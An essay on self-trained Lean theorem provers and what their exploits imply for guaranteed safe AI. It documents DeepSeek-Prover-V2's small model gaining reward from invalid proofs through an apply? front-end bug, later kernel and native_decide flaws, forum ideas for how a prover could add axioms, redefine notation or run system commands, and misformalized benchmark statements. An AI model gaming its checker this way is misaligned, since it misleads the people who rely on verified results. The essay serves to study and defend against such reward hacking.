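# What the exploits of self-trained theorem provers imply for guaranteed safe AI

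## Proof checking, prover self-training and the two ways an accepted proof can mislead

Automated theorem provers are programs that find mathematical proofs, and most current ones are language models. They write their proofs for a proof assistant, which is software that lets people state mathematical claims in an exact notation and mechanically checks whether a proposed proof establishes a given claim. Developers also use this check to select training data. A model can write thousands of candidate proofs, and the developers train it further on the ones that pass, often without anyone having read them.

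This practice, called prover self-training, has produced strong specialized provers, and general-purpose models have since caught up with them. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a simple loop with feedback from the proof assistant Lean and obtained checked proofs for 670 of the 672 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench. But provers have earned credit for proofs that exploited flaws in the checking software, and for proofs of statements that did not express what their writers meant.

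*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A verifier certifies that the system meets a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) relative to a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings). Here too, people would rely on a formal certificate that they mostly would not work through themselves. What does experience with self-trained provers imply for such certificates?

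### A theorem in Lean

A theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem take_and_return (a b : Nat) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

The formal statement is everything between the theorem's name and `:=`. It introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and an assumption, `h`, that `b` is at most `a`. The conclusion is that subtracting `b` from `a` and then adding `b` back gives `a`. The second line is the proof, which applies a theorem from Lean's library to `h`. The assumption is necessary because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 rather than 2.

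Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so it checks a proof by type checking. A compiler uses the same sort of test to reject a program that passes text to a function that takes a number.

People seldom write the full expression by hand. The second line could instead read `by omega`, where `omega` is a tactic, a program that searches for a proof. Lean's front end first translates the source code into an expression in Lean's core theory, a much simpler language than the one people write. According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, a parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, macros replace abbreviations with more basic syntax, and the elaborator runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left implicit. The proof kernel, a small program, then checks whether the resulting expression follows the theory's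 rules. This limits the damage a faulty tactic can do, because the kernel still has to check whatever the tactic produces.

However, the front end translates the statement as well as the proof. Users can add their own notation to Lean, so a line of source code may not mean what it appears to mean. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, observed that discussions of small kernels often overlook this. The checker works on an internal representation while the reader sees text, and a reader who does not understand how the two correspond has no reason to believe the result.

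A proof may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three standard axioms let mathematicians treat equivalent propositions as equal, choose an element from any non-empty type, and identify related elements when forming a quotient. Users may declare others, and Lean cannot check whether these are consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter gives the extreme case in which a user declares falsehood as an axiom and can then prove that 2 = 5. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems.

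The placeholder `sorry` uses a special axiom to stand in for a proof, so a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. Benchmarks pose each problem as a statement followed by `sorry`, which the prover has to replace with a proof. A leftover `sorry` is easy to miss when it is in a lemma that the theorem relies on, because the editor still shows check marks beside the theorem. Only the list of axioms the theorem depends on reveals it.

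The trusted base is all the software and assumptions that must be right for an accepted proof to count. What it includes depends on how the proof is checked. The strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. The user must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that the checkers do not all share a bug, and that the person who wrote the statement made no mistake. The chapter recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI and competitions with large rewards. It also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same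 category as malicious code.

### Training on accepted proofs

The simplest form of prover self-training is expert iteration, which *LeanPolish* (2026) describes as training on the verified output of search. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, used a typical version:

1. The current model samples K proofs for each formal statement in the training set.
2. Lean checks every sample. The developers keep the successful ones and remove duplicates.
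3. They fine-tune the model on these proofs together with earlier training data, which makes proofs of this sort more probable.
4. The new model goes back to the first step.

Two rounds raised their model's success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, from 32.8% to 34.0% and then to 34.8%, with 32 samples per problem. These figures are out of date, but the procedure is still used. *Compile to Compress* (2026) applies it to sequences of failed and repaired proofs, and *OptProver* (2026) reports the usual pattern of a large gain in the first round and smaller ones afterwards. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) uses the same loop to train a model to shorten proofs. The model proposes four simplifications of each proof, and the shortest version that compiles becomes a candidate for the next round of training.

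The goal of the loop has an exact form. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the proof $y$ when given the statement $x$, and let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if the checker accepts $y$ as a proof of $x$ and 0 if it does not. The objective is expected acceptance:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big].$$

Fine-tuning on accepted proofs maximizes something slightly different, namely the average log-probability of those proofs. A derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects the two. Suppose the samples come from the previous round's model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and that this model gives some probability to every proof the new one might write. Reweighting the samples and using the inequality $u \ge 1+\log u$ gives

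$$J(\theta)=\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,C(x,y)\right]\;\ge\;\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[C(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective. The two sides are equal at the start of a round, when the new model is still the old one, so any increase in the right-hand side guarantees at least as large an increase in expected acceptance. Whether $y$ is a valid proof and whether $x$ means what its author intended affect either side only through the checker's verdict, $C$.

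Reinforcement learning with a checker reward pursues the same goal but also uses the failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, sampled 32 candidate proofs for each statement, rewarded those that Lean fully validated and penalized the rest. Each proof then received a weight, its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th proof. Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more probable and proofs with a negative advantage less probable. Expert iteration, by contrast, drops the failures from the data, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) credits this omission for the stability of such methods. The distance between the two is smaller than the names suggest. *RL in Name Only? (2025)* argues that, when a verifier gives a plain yes or no and every token of an answer shares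 its advantage, the update is close to supervised learning on accepted and rejected samples with different weights.

Those weights matter for exploits because a lone success on a hard statement changes the model more than any single success on an easy one. If 16 of 32 proofs pass, each accepted proof has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 5.5, whatever the sizes of the reward and the penalty. A proof that passes because of a software flaw may well be a lone success of this kind. Zhang and colleagues selected their training statements by how many of 32 trial proofs had passed, and such a filter can remove the extreme cases. They also ignored compiler warnings as long as compilation and verification succeeded. This is harmless for redundant proof steps, but Lean also reports a leftover `sorry` as a warning, so a training setup that ignores warnings has to check for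 `sorry` in some other way.

### From acceptance to belief

Suppose someone writes a formal statement $S$ to express an informal claim $P$, and Lean accepts a proof of $S$. Acceptance certifies that the proof establishes $S$, given the axioms it uses, but certifies nothing about $P$. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) draw the same trust boundary in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. They write that the kernel guarantees the link between proof and formal statement, and that people must validate everything before and after that link by other means.

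A reader must take two steps to conclude that $P$ is true. The first goes from "the checker accepted this" to "this is a proof of $S$", and it holds only if the checker is right. The second goes from $S$ to $P$, and it holds only if $S$ is faithful, meaning what its author intended. Pollack separated the same two problems in 1997. He argued that a machine can check whether a file contains a derivation, though one may still ask why to trust the machine. He also argued that no machine can check whether the theorem has the meaning claimed for it, because that meaning is informal. He allowed that this might change in the distant future if mathematicians did all their work formally. They would then state new conjectures using formal notions that everybody already accepted, and the problem would not arise again for each theorem.

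The first step fails when a checker loophole, a flaw in the kernel or the software around it, lets an invalid proof count as valid. Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that verifying a Lean type checker uncovered a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug that let them avoid ordinary kernel verification.

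The second step can fail even when the checker works perfectly, because of the specification gap, the difference between what the formal statement means and what its author intended. A small change to the theorem about `a` and `b` can create this gap. Replacing the assumption `b ≤ a` with `b < 0` makes the statement vacuous. No natural number is below zero, so anything follows from the assumption, including `a = a + 1`, and a correct kernel will accept the proof. Deleting the assumption instead makes the statement false, so no prover, however good, can legitimately prove it. The gap can therefore make a prover look better or worse than it is, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects on reported scores in their audit of five benchmarks.

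Contradictory axioms also make everything provable, and which of the two cases they belong to depends on who introduced them. If the prover adds a false axiom to its submission and the evaluation software doesn't check for added axioms, that is a checker loophole. If the author of the problem wrote contradictory assumptions into the statement, the statement is not faithful.

Self-training rewards any proof the checker accepts, whether or not it establishes the intended claim. For a given statement, the probability of acceptance is the probability that the model produces a valid proof that passes plus the probability that it produces an invalid proof that passes. If the statement is false, the first term is zero (provided Lean's logic is sound), and a loophole is the only source of reward. If the statement is vacuous, the first term may be close to one, and the model is rewarded for valid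 proofs that have no bearing on the intended claim. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells mathematicians in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut. Better checking software can address loopholes in the checker, but not the specification gap between the formal statement and the intended claim.

Checker loopholes and misformalized theorems need different remedies. A second, independent checker can expose a loophole in the first, and one patch closes it for every statement. But two correct checkers will both accept a valid proof of a misformalized theorem, and each such theorem has to be repaired separately. Provers can help find some of these errors. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on open research conjectures in Lean and obtained short disproofs of several, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture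 that lacked a hypothesis. A sudden disproof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement. However, disproofs catch only statements that are too strong, because a statement that is too weak simply gets proved.

Pollack pointed out that a reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof, however long, and needs to read only the statement, the outstanding assumptions and the definitions the statement depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, his example, those definitions are little more than natural numbers, addition and powers. But a specification that an AI system must never cause harm to a human needs definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize.

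## How invalid proofs got past the checking software

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, is the best-documented case of a prover that learned to exploit a loophole in a proof checker. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained both using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, far more than any earlier prover.

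When the prompt asked for a proof without written-out reasoning, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and the large model solved only 16. The large model did better on every other benchmark in this mode. The small model solved thirteen problems that the large model had not solved at all. In the first version of their report, Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill that the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. They found that its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two items from Lean's library concerning the sizes of sets, which the large model did not use. They printed two of these proofs in an appendix.

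Both proofs were invalid, and outsiders noticed within a day. Jiang (2025) had started a thread about the model, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. There, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, agreed that something looked wrong because the proof did not use most of the problem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through another checking tool, the Kimina Lean Server, which classed it as relying on `sorry`. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, also raised the concern publicly.

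Finding the cause took longer. Auguste Poiroux ran DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and at first reported no problems. Pietro Monticone then found a proof among them that used `apply?`. Poiroux's tool had missed it, as the original check had, because both relied on a warning that Lean 4.9.0 did not issue in this case. Participants first suspected the program that passes proofs to Lean, then a limit on the number of messages. On 2 May Thomas Zhu traced the problem to Lean's own front end.

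### The `apply?` bug

The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for theorems that might help with the current goal and suggests them to the user. If none of the suggestions finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can keep working on the proof, and Lean normally warns that the theorem is incomplete.

Lean versions up to 4.12.0 could fail to give this warning. Zhu found that `apply?` sometimes filled the gap without logging anything, and that this also suppressed later errors in the same theorem. One kind of suppressed error made Lean discard the theorem before the kernel had checked it, and Lean still reported no problem. According to Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of DeepSeek's prover, the company's software judged proofs by Lean's messages, so it accepted a proof if Lean reported no problem. It lacked a simple check that the theorem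 existed once Lean had finished.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the main routine checks available at the time and noted which would have caught the invalid proofs. Users in Jiang's thread ran the tools and confirmed the last row of the table.

| Check | Result for the invalid proofs in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|
| Build the file and look for errors | Passes, because Lean suppressed the errors |
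| Replay the compiled theorems through the kernel (lean4checker) | Passes, because the discarded theorem is not there to replay |
| List the theorem's axioms (`#print axioms`) | Fails, because Lean does not know the theorem |
| Compare the submission with a reference file (Lean autograder, SafeVerify) | Fails, because the theorem is missing from the submission |

Rute called the kernel replay the gold standard in general, but on its own it would have missed this bug. The axiom report is meant to reveal `sorry` by listing the axiom behind it, `sorryAx`. Here it would have caught the bug, but only by giving an error that the theorem didn't exist.

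While investigating, Zhu came across a separate bug in the axiom report. In Lean 4.19.0, the newest version at the time, the report could list no axioms for a theorem whose proof was a bare `sorry`. Lean still raised an error in that case, so a build would have failed. Each of the two bugs therefore broke one routine check but left another working. Zhu recommended running both checks, and Rute worried that a future bug might break all the checks at once.

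People who work on Lean objected to calling the `apply?` problem a soundness bug, a term they reserve for a kernel that accepts an invalid proof. In a related Lean Zulip (2025) thread, Kim Morrison described it as a user interface bug, a dropped error message. The apparent proof of a falsehood could not be used to prove anything else, because Lean had never stored it. That matters to mathematicians, who build theorems on top of one another. But a training loop uses only the checker's verdict, and a dropped error message can make an invalid proof pass just as a faulty kernel can.

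### How far the damage went

Three published proofs definitely exploited the bug: the small model's solutions to two Putnam problems, A4 from 2005 and B4 from 2007, and one proof in the validation half of miniF2F. The miniF2F problem is to prove that *n* non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least *n*. The submitted proof included the general inequality behind this result as an intermediate step, with `apply?` in place of its proof.

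The large model's main results held up. The developer of SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, adapted the tool to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on all 439 released miniF2F proofs. One proof ran out of memory but passed on a larger machine, and only the known invalid proof failed. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 solutions with SafeVerify in June 2025, and all passed. But he lowered the total to 47 because two of the formal statements contained errors that made them much easier than the original problems.

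DeepSeek revised its report in the summer of 2025. According to posts in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and describes the behaviour as noticeably absent from the large model's outputs. DeepSeek also removed the invalid miniF2F proof from its released files and lowered the relevant count of solved validation problems from 18 to 17.

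GasStationManager inferred from this correction that the large model had written the invalid miniF2F proof, since the table in question reports that model's results. That would contradict the claim about the large model's outputs. However, the first version of the report suggests that a small prover may have written this proof too. Ren and colleagues collected the validation results over the course of training. They credit a general-purpose model that split each problem into steps and a 7-billion-parameter prover that proved the steps with a success rate of 90.2% on these problems, which corresponds to 220 of the 222 they solved.

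Whichever model it was, the training curriculum included these validation problems, and DeepSeek added Lean-verified proofs to its fine-tuning data. So the developers may well have trained a model on an invalid proof that their checker had accepted.

There is good circumstantial evidence that the small model learned the exploit from such rewards. Xin said he had not observed `apply?` in any proof by the previous model, which DeepSeek had checked in the same way. Zhu at first thought that the combination of `apply?` with other unusual code was a coincidence, but he changed his mind after finding that `Cardinal.toNat`, which the small model used "completely out of the blue", helped to trigger the bug. The reward scheme also favours such a discovery, because DeepSeek compared 32 proofs of each theorem and, as the previous section showed, a single success among 32 attempts receives a very large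 weight. This evidence does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning before it. Nor does it show that the model understood the bug, since the model only had to write `apply?` in the right surroundings a few times and receive credit.

### The audit of the small model on PutnamBench

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often the small model still produced such proofs while comparing two ways of using a prover without further training. In plain sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently of one another. In their tree search, the model first proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, then writes proofs based on each. The search gives more attempts to steps whose proofs compile or that get high ratings from a separate prompt. Both methods get the same number of complete proof attempts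 per problem.

Vamshi and Yang first counted a problem as solved if a proof compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof, whether or not it looked suspicious, and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`. The results for the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench's 659 problems were:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted solutions | Removed by the audit | Remaining |
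|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

These are single runs, so the exact numbers would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Still, the additional plain samples achieved little. Four times as many attempts yielded five more accepted solutions, but only one more that survived the audit.

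Part of the reason is the way benchmarks count. A problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. Suppose each attempt has a probability $e$ of producing an invalid proof that the checker accepts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

$$1-(1-e)^k.$$

When $e$ is 1%, this is about 28% for 32 attempts and 72% for 128. An exploit that appears in one in a hundred proofs can therefore account for a large share of a benchmark score.

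Tree search produced more invalid solutions than plain sampling, but Vamshi and Yang do not conclude that the search procedure was the cause. Their results support this caution, since at 128 attempts the audit removed 43% of the accepted solutions from tree search and 44% from plain sampling, and tree search remained well ahead afterwards. They suggest that search may increase the number of exploits from a model that already produces them, without introducing a new kind.

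In the same audit, the small DeepSeek model sometimes wrote the suspicious pattern on the miniF2F test set and on two physics benchmarks, but none of those attempts both compiled and depended on `sorryAx`. On one physics benchmark, the pattern appeared for only 1 of 200 problems. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model doesn't know formalized physics well enough to write the surrounding code the exploit needs, though they did not test this explanation.

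They found no successful proof that depended on `sorryAx` from either of the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. The Goedel-Prover result is more informative because it includes PutnamBench, where the exploits occurred, whereas the paper's table of PutnamBench results has no entry for Kimina-Prover. So self-training against Lean does not always lead to this exploit.

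Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, which no longer has the original front-end bug. When Morrison tested a similar false proof in that version, Lean stored the theorem together with its dependence on `sorry`. The model therefore still wrote such proofs after the bug was gone, and a weak evaluation could still accept them. For example, a scan of the source code for the word `sorry` finds nothing when `apply?` inserts it. In 2025 the Kimina Lean Server, which Vamshi and Yang also used, had correctly classed one of DeepSeek's printed proofs as incomplete, so a stricter reading of the server's output might have caught some of these proofs even without the audit.

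### Submissions that change what Lean checks

Participants in Jiang's thread discussed ways a prover that writes whole blocks of Lean code could exploit that freedom. It could introduce a new axiom, change the meaning of a symbol in the statement or run commands on the computer that does the checking. David Xu demonstrated the change of meaning by redefining the square root notation so that Lean accepted a theorem that appeared to say 2 = √2. SafeVerify rejected it because the theorem's internal form differed from that of the reference statement.

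Leni Aniva proposed an option to forbid new axioms for the rest of a file. Mario Carneiro pointed out that this would work only until the prover learned to switch the option off. Zhu thought a prover was very unlikely to run system commands because the training data contained no examples. Alex Meiburg disagreed, arguing that a language model has been exposed to Lean code that communicates with the operating system, and might try this once for an innocent reason and be rewarded for it. Nobody in the thread reported a prover that had run system commands.

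The more robust remedy is to prevent the submission from altering the statement or the final check. The Comparator tool described in the previous section does this. It confirms that the submission proves the trusted statement, so it should also reject a submission in which the theorem is missing, as it was in DeepSeek's case.

GasStationManager advised developers to use the safest available check during training, not just for the final evaluation. This slows training, but a model that has learned from invalid proofs is harder to correct than a benchmark score.

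### Compiled evaluation

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. For example, one can prove that a large number is prime by running a program that tests for primality. Lean's kernel can do such calculations itself, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the program to machine code, runs it and accepts the result.

As Rute explained in Jiang's thread, `native_decide` does not go through the trusted kernel, and a careless user can prove a falsehood with it. It also does not produce a full proof that another program could replay. A user who relies on it has to trust the compiler and the compiled code as well as the kernel, which makes the trusted base much larger.

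In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described a flaw in this part of Lean in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The article shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with check marks beside it in the editor. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the flaw, and the developers fixed it in the first release candidate for 4.34.0. The company's researchers found it by deliberately inspecting the software while trying out a new method of code review with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, not through a prover that had learned to exploit it from its rewards.

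Axiom reports offer some protection against compiled evaluation in general. SafeVerify rejects proofs by `native_decide` because they rely on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. But a strict evaluator also rejects valid proofs that use compiled calculations for speed. *ProofGate*, an audit tool for published provers, both inspects axioms and searches for banned tactics. Such strictness is reasonable for training, where losing some valid proofs does less harm than rewarding invalid ones.

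### Bugs in the kernel

The flaws described so far lay outside the kernel, but in July 2026 the kernel itself turned out to be flawed. This undermined the usual reason for trusting the software, which is that the kernel is small and nothing counts as a theorem until the kernel has checked it.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted this. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to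 a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and Joachim Breitner then reviewed it.

When a definition reads a field from a structure, Lean's kernel should check that the value is a structure of the right kind. According to a security advisory from Openwall (2026), the kernel failed to do this inside certain nested type definitions. It could therefore accept a value of one type as another, which was enough to derive a contradiction. The advisory lists all versions of Lean 4 through 4.31.0 as affected.

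Most of the defences that worked against the earlier flaws do not help here. The theorem existed, its statement was correct and the proof used no axioms, so an axiom report would have shown nothing suspicious. Replaying the proof through the same kernel would have repeated the mistake. However, the exploit required a program that runs inside Lean while it builds a project or imports a file, so an evaluator could block it by allowing only ordinary proof steps. Evaluators who accept arbitrary Lean code do not have this protection.

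The assumption that the kernel is sound therefore needs qualifying. The bug showed that the program that implements Lean's logic had accepted something the logic forbids, not that the logic itself is contradictory. A developer's report that the kernel accepted a proof is evidence about a particular version of that program, and for a long time the program could accept a proof of a false statement.

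People have also used AI to search for contradictions in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. In these searches and the Collatz disproof, people used AI to help find or demonstrate kernel flaws, whereas DeepSeek's prover came to exploit a flaw because the training software rewarded it. The kernel cases show that current AI systems can help with such discoveries, but not that a prover has learned to exploit a kernel bug during training. The concern is that the same ability might also appear in a training run, where nobody has asked for it and nobody reports the bug.

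Even a fix released within an hour protects only those who install it, and researchers have good reasons to stay on old versions. When one user in Jiang's thread moved DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs from Lean 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, the new version rejected 73 of them, mostly because library theorems had been renamed. DeepSeek was using a version of Lean with a bug that later versions no longer had. Old versions can stay in use for a long time. Vamshi and Yang's audit appeared in August 2026 but used Lean 4.15.0, which Openwall lists as vulnerable to the kernel bug, though nothing suggests that the bug affected their results.

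Independent kernels address the problem more directly, since a proof that exploits a mistake in one program will often fail in another. The benefit depends on how different the programs are. The false Collatz disproof also passed an older independent checker written by other people. Programmers who implement the same theory may misunderstand the same difficult passage or copy the same design. Comparator can run an independent checker alongside Lean's kernel, which makes an undetected error less likely but does not rule it out.

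A verified kernel comes with a proof that the checking program follows the rules of the theory. Carneiro's Lean4Lean project is working towards such a proof for Lean. The proof would rule out a missing check like the one behind the Collatz disproof, provided the formal description of the rules includes that check. Users would still have to trust that description, the compiler, the hardware and the consistency of the theory.

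Proofs are also permanent records, so after a kernel fix, anyone can run old proofs through the corrected version and see which ones fail.

### Whether experts would notice

The last safeguard is a person who notices that the result looks suspicious. A wager made in September 2026 is on whether a flawed AI proof will survive expert review.

Those who expect reviewers to catch the flaw can point to how quickly reviewers have done so in the past. Wang Jingting and Rute noticed something wrong with DeepSeek's appendix proofs just by reading them. Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to an obvious contradiction within three days. Experts can also run several checkers and inspect the axioms, and they are likely to take particular care over a surprising result.

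This last point has a simple mathematical form. Let $v$ be the probability that a prover finds a valid proof of a given statement and $e$ the probability that it instead submits an invalid proof that passes. Then the probability that an accepted proof is valid is

$$P(\text{valid}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{v}{v+e}.$$

For an easy exercise, $v$ is much larger than $e$, so acceptance is strong evidence that the proof is valid. For a famous open problem, $v$ may be so small that even a very rare exploit is the more likely explanation, so experts are right to distrust a sudden solution. If $v$ is one in a million and $e$ is one in a hundred thousand, an accepted proof has about a 9% chance of being valid.

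The same formula shows that review is weaker for technical lemmas that everyone expects to be true. They arouse no suspicion, although they may be hard enough for $v$ to be small. Long proofs are also difficult to review. One Lean proof in DeepSeek's report runs to about ten pages and repeats the same steps many times. Few reviewers would read many such proofs line by line, especially when the proof checker was meant to spare them that work.

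The DeepSeek case provides evidence for the pessimists. Before any outsider saw the invalid proofs, Ren and colleagues had examined the small model's outputs, noticed the unusual pattern and described it as a new skill. They were experts in the field looking directly at the exploit, but they believed Lean had verified it. Wang and Rute did better because they asked whether the argument made sense without assuming that the checker was right. I expect reviewers to keep catching invalid proofs of famous conjectures, but to be much less reliable with long proofs of unremarkable statements.

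## How misformalized theorems pass a correct checker

A flawless proof checker would have rejected every invalid proof described so far. It would still accept a valid proof of a misformalized theorem, whose formal statement differs from what its author meant. Such errors occur even in statements written and reviewed by experts, and training on accepted proofs favours those that make a theorem easier to prove.

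### What an error does to the theorem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort errors mainly by cause. A specification error leaves something out of the formal statement, and a formalization error translates something wrongly. The distinction tells maintainers whether to add content or correct it. Only the resulting statement affects a prover, and it may be unprovable, weaker than intended, vacuous or about something else.

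The same kind of formalization error can make a theorem easier or harder to prove. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, omissions typically make a problem easier, which is true if the missing part belongs to the conclusion. But a theorem that lacks an assumption claims more than the original, so it may be harder to prove or even false.

It may also be harmless, as in one of their examples. The exercise is to find, for a linear map *T* on a finite-dimensional vector space, a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the null space of *T* (the vectors that *T* sends to zero) and that *T* maps onto its whole range. The Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise, because it omits the words "finite-dimensional", which the audit wrongly describes as essential. In any vector space, the axiom of choice, which is standard in Lean, guarantees that the null space has a complement,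 and this is the required subspace.

Subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero in Lean, is a common way to make a theorem false. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares two sets. *M* contains *a*² + 1 for every positive whole number *a*, and *N* contains *b*² − 4*b* + 5 for every positive whole number *b*. The second formula equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, so *N* contains everything in *M* and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes the first few members of *N*:

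| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, *N* no longer contains 1 or 2, while *M* still contains 2. *N* is now the smaller set, so the theorem is false. The formula in the Lean file looks just like the one in the problem, so a reader who forgets the convention will see nothing wrong.

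Two errors in the same statement can also have opposite effects. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, is to show that if you mark the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane, you get at least 1,991 marked points. The first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct, so it was false, since 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint. But it also counted the midpoint of each point with itself, which adds marked points and makes the bound easier to reach. Correcting only the first error would have made the theorem provable but too weak. The later version corrects both.

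A weakened theorem is true and provable but establishes less than its author wanted. For example, one algebra exercise is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. (A Sylow *p*-subgroup is a maximal subgroup among those whose size is a power of *p*.) The usual proof counts the subgroups of order 13. Their number must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, so there is only one, which makes it normal. The Lean version leaves out the requirements that *p* be prime and divide 312. A prover can therefore choose *p* = 1, for which the Sylow subgroup contains only the identity element. That subgroup is normal in every group, so the proof uses no facts about 312.

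A formalized theorem is also weaker if it leaves out part of the original problem. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F include only the inequality.

An earlier version of CombiBench contained a vacuous theorem about an infinite repeating word *W*, made up of two letters, whose shortest period *N* is greater than 2ⁿ. To express that *N* is the shortest period, the Lean version assumed that no smaller number is a period:

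```
∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and every word has period 0, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. Since *n* is at least 1, *N* is greater than 2, so the assumption also covers 0 and implies that 0 is not a period of *W*, which is a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives this contradiction and immediately concludes the theorem, without any argument about the words in question. The kernel correctly accepted this proof. Restricting the assumption to numbers greater than 0 fixes the error.

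Another FormalMath problem also goes wrong at zero, though the error is harder to spot. The problem supposes that, for every positive *n*, the numbers *a*_d for all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ. The goal is to prove that *n* divides *a*_n. The Lean version omits the condition that *n* is positive. Lean's library assigns no divisors to 0, so for *n* = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues correctly list this as a missing condition, but the effect is again a vacuous theorem.

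Finally, a formal theorem can be sound and interesting but differ from the problem it is meant to formalize. A 1981 IMO problem defines a function *f* by three rules, and the task is to find *f*(4, 1981). In miniF2F, the theorem is instead that *f*(4, *y* + 1) = 2^(*f*(4, *y*) + 3) − 3. Proving this is a major step towards the answer, but the solver still has to find the starting value and work out the result.
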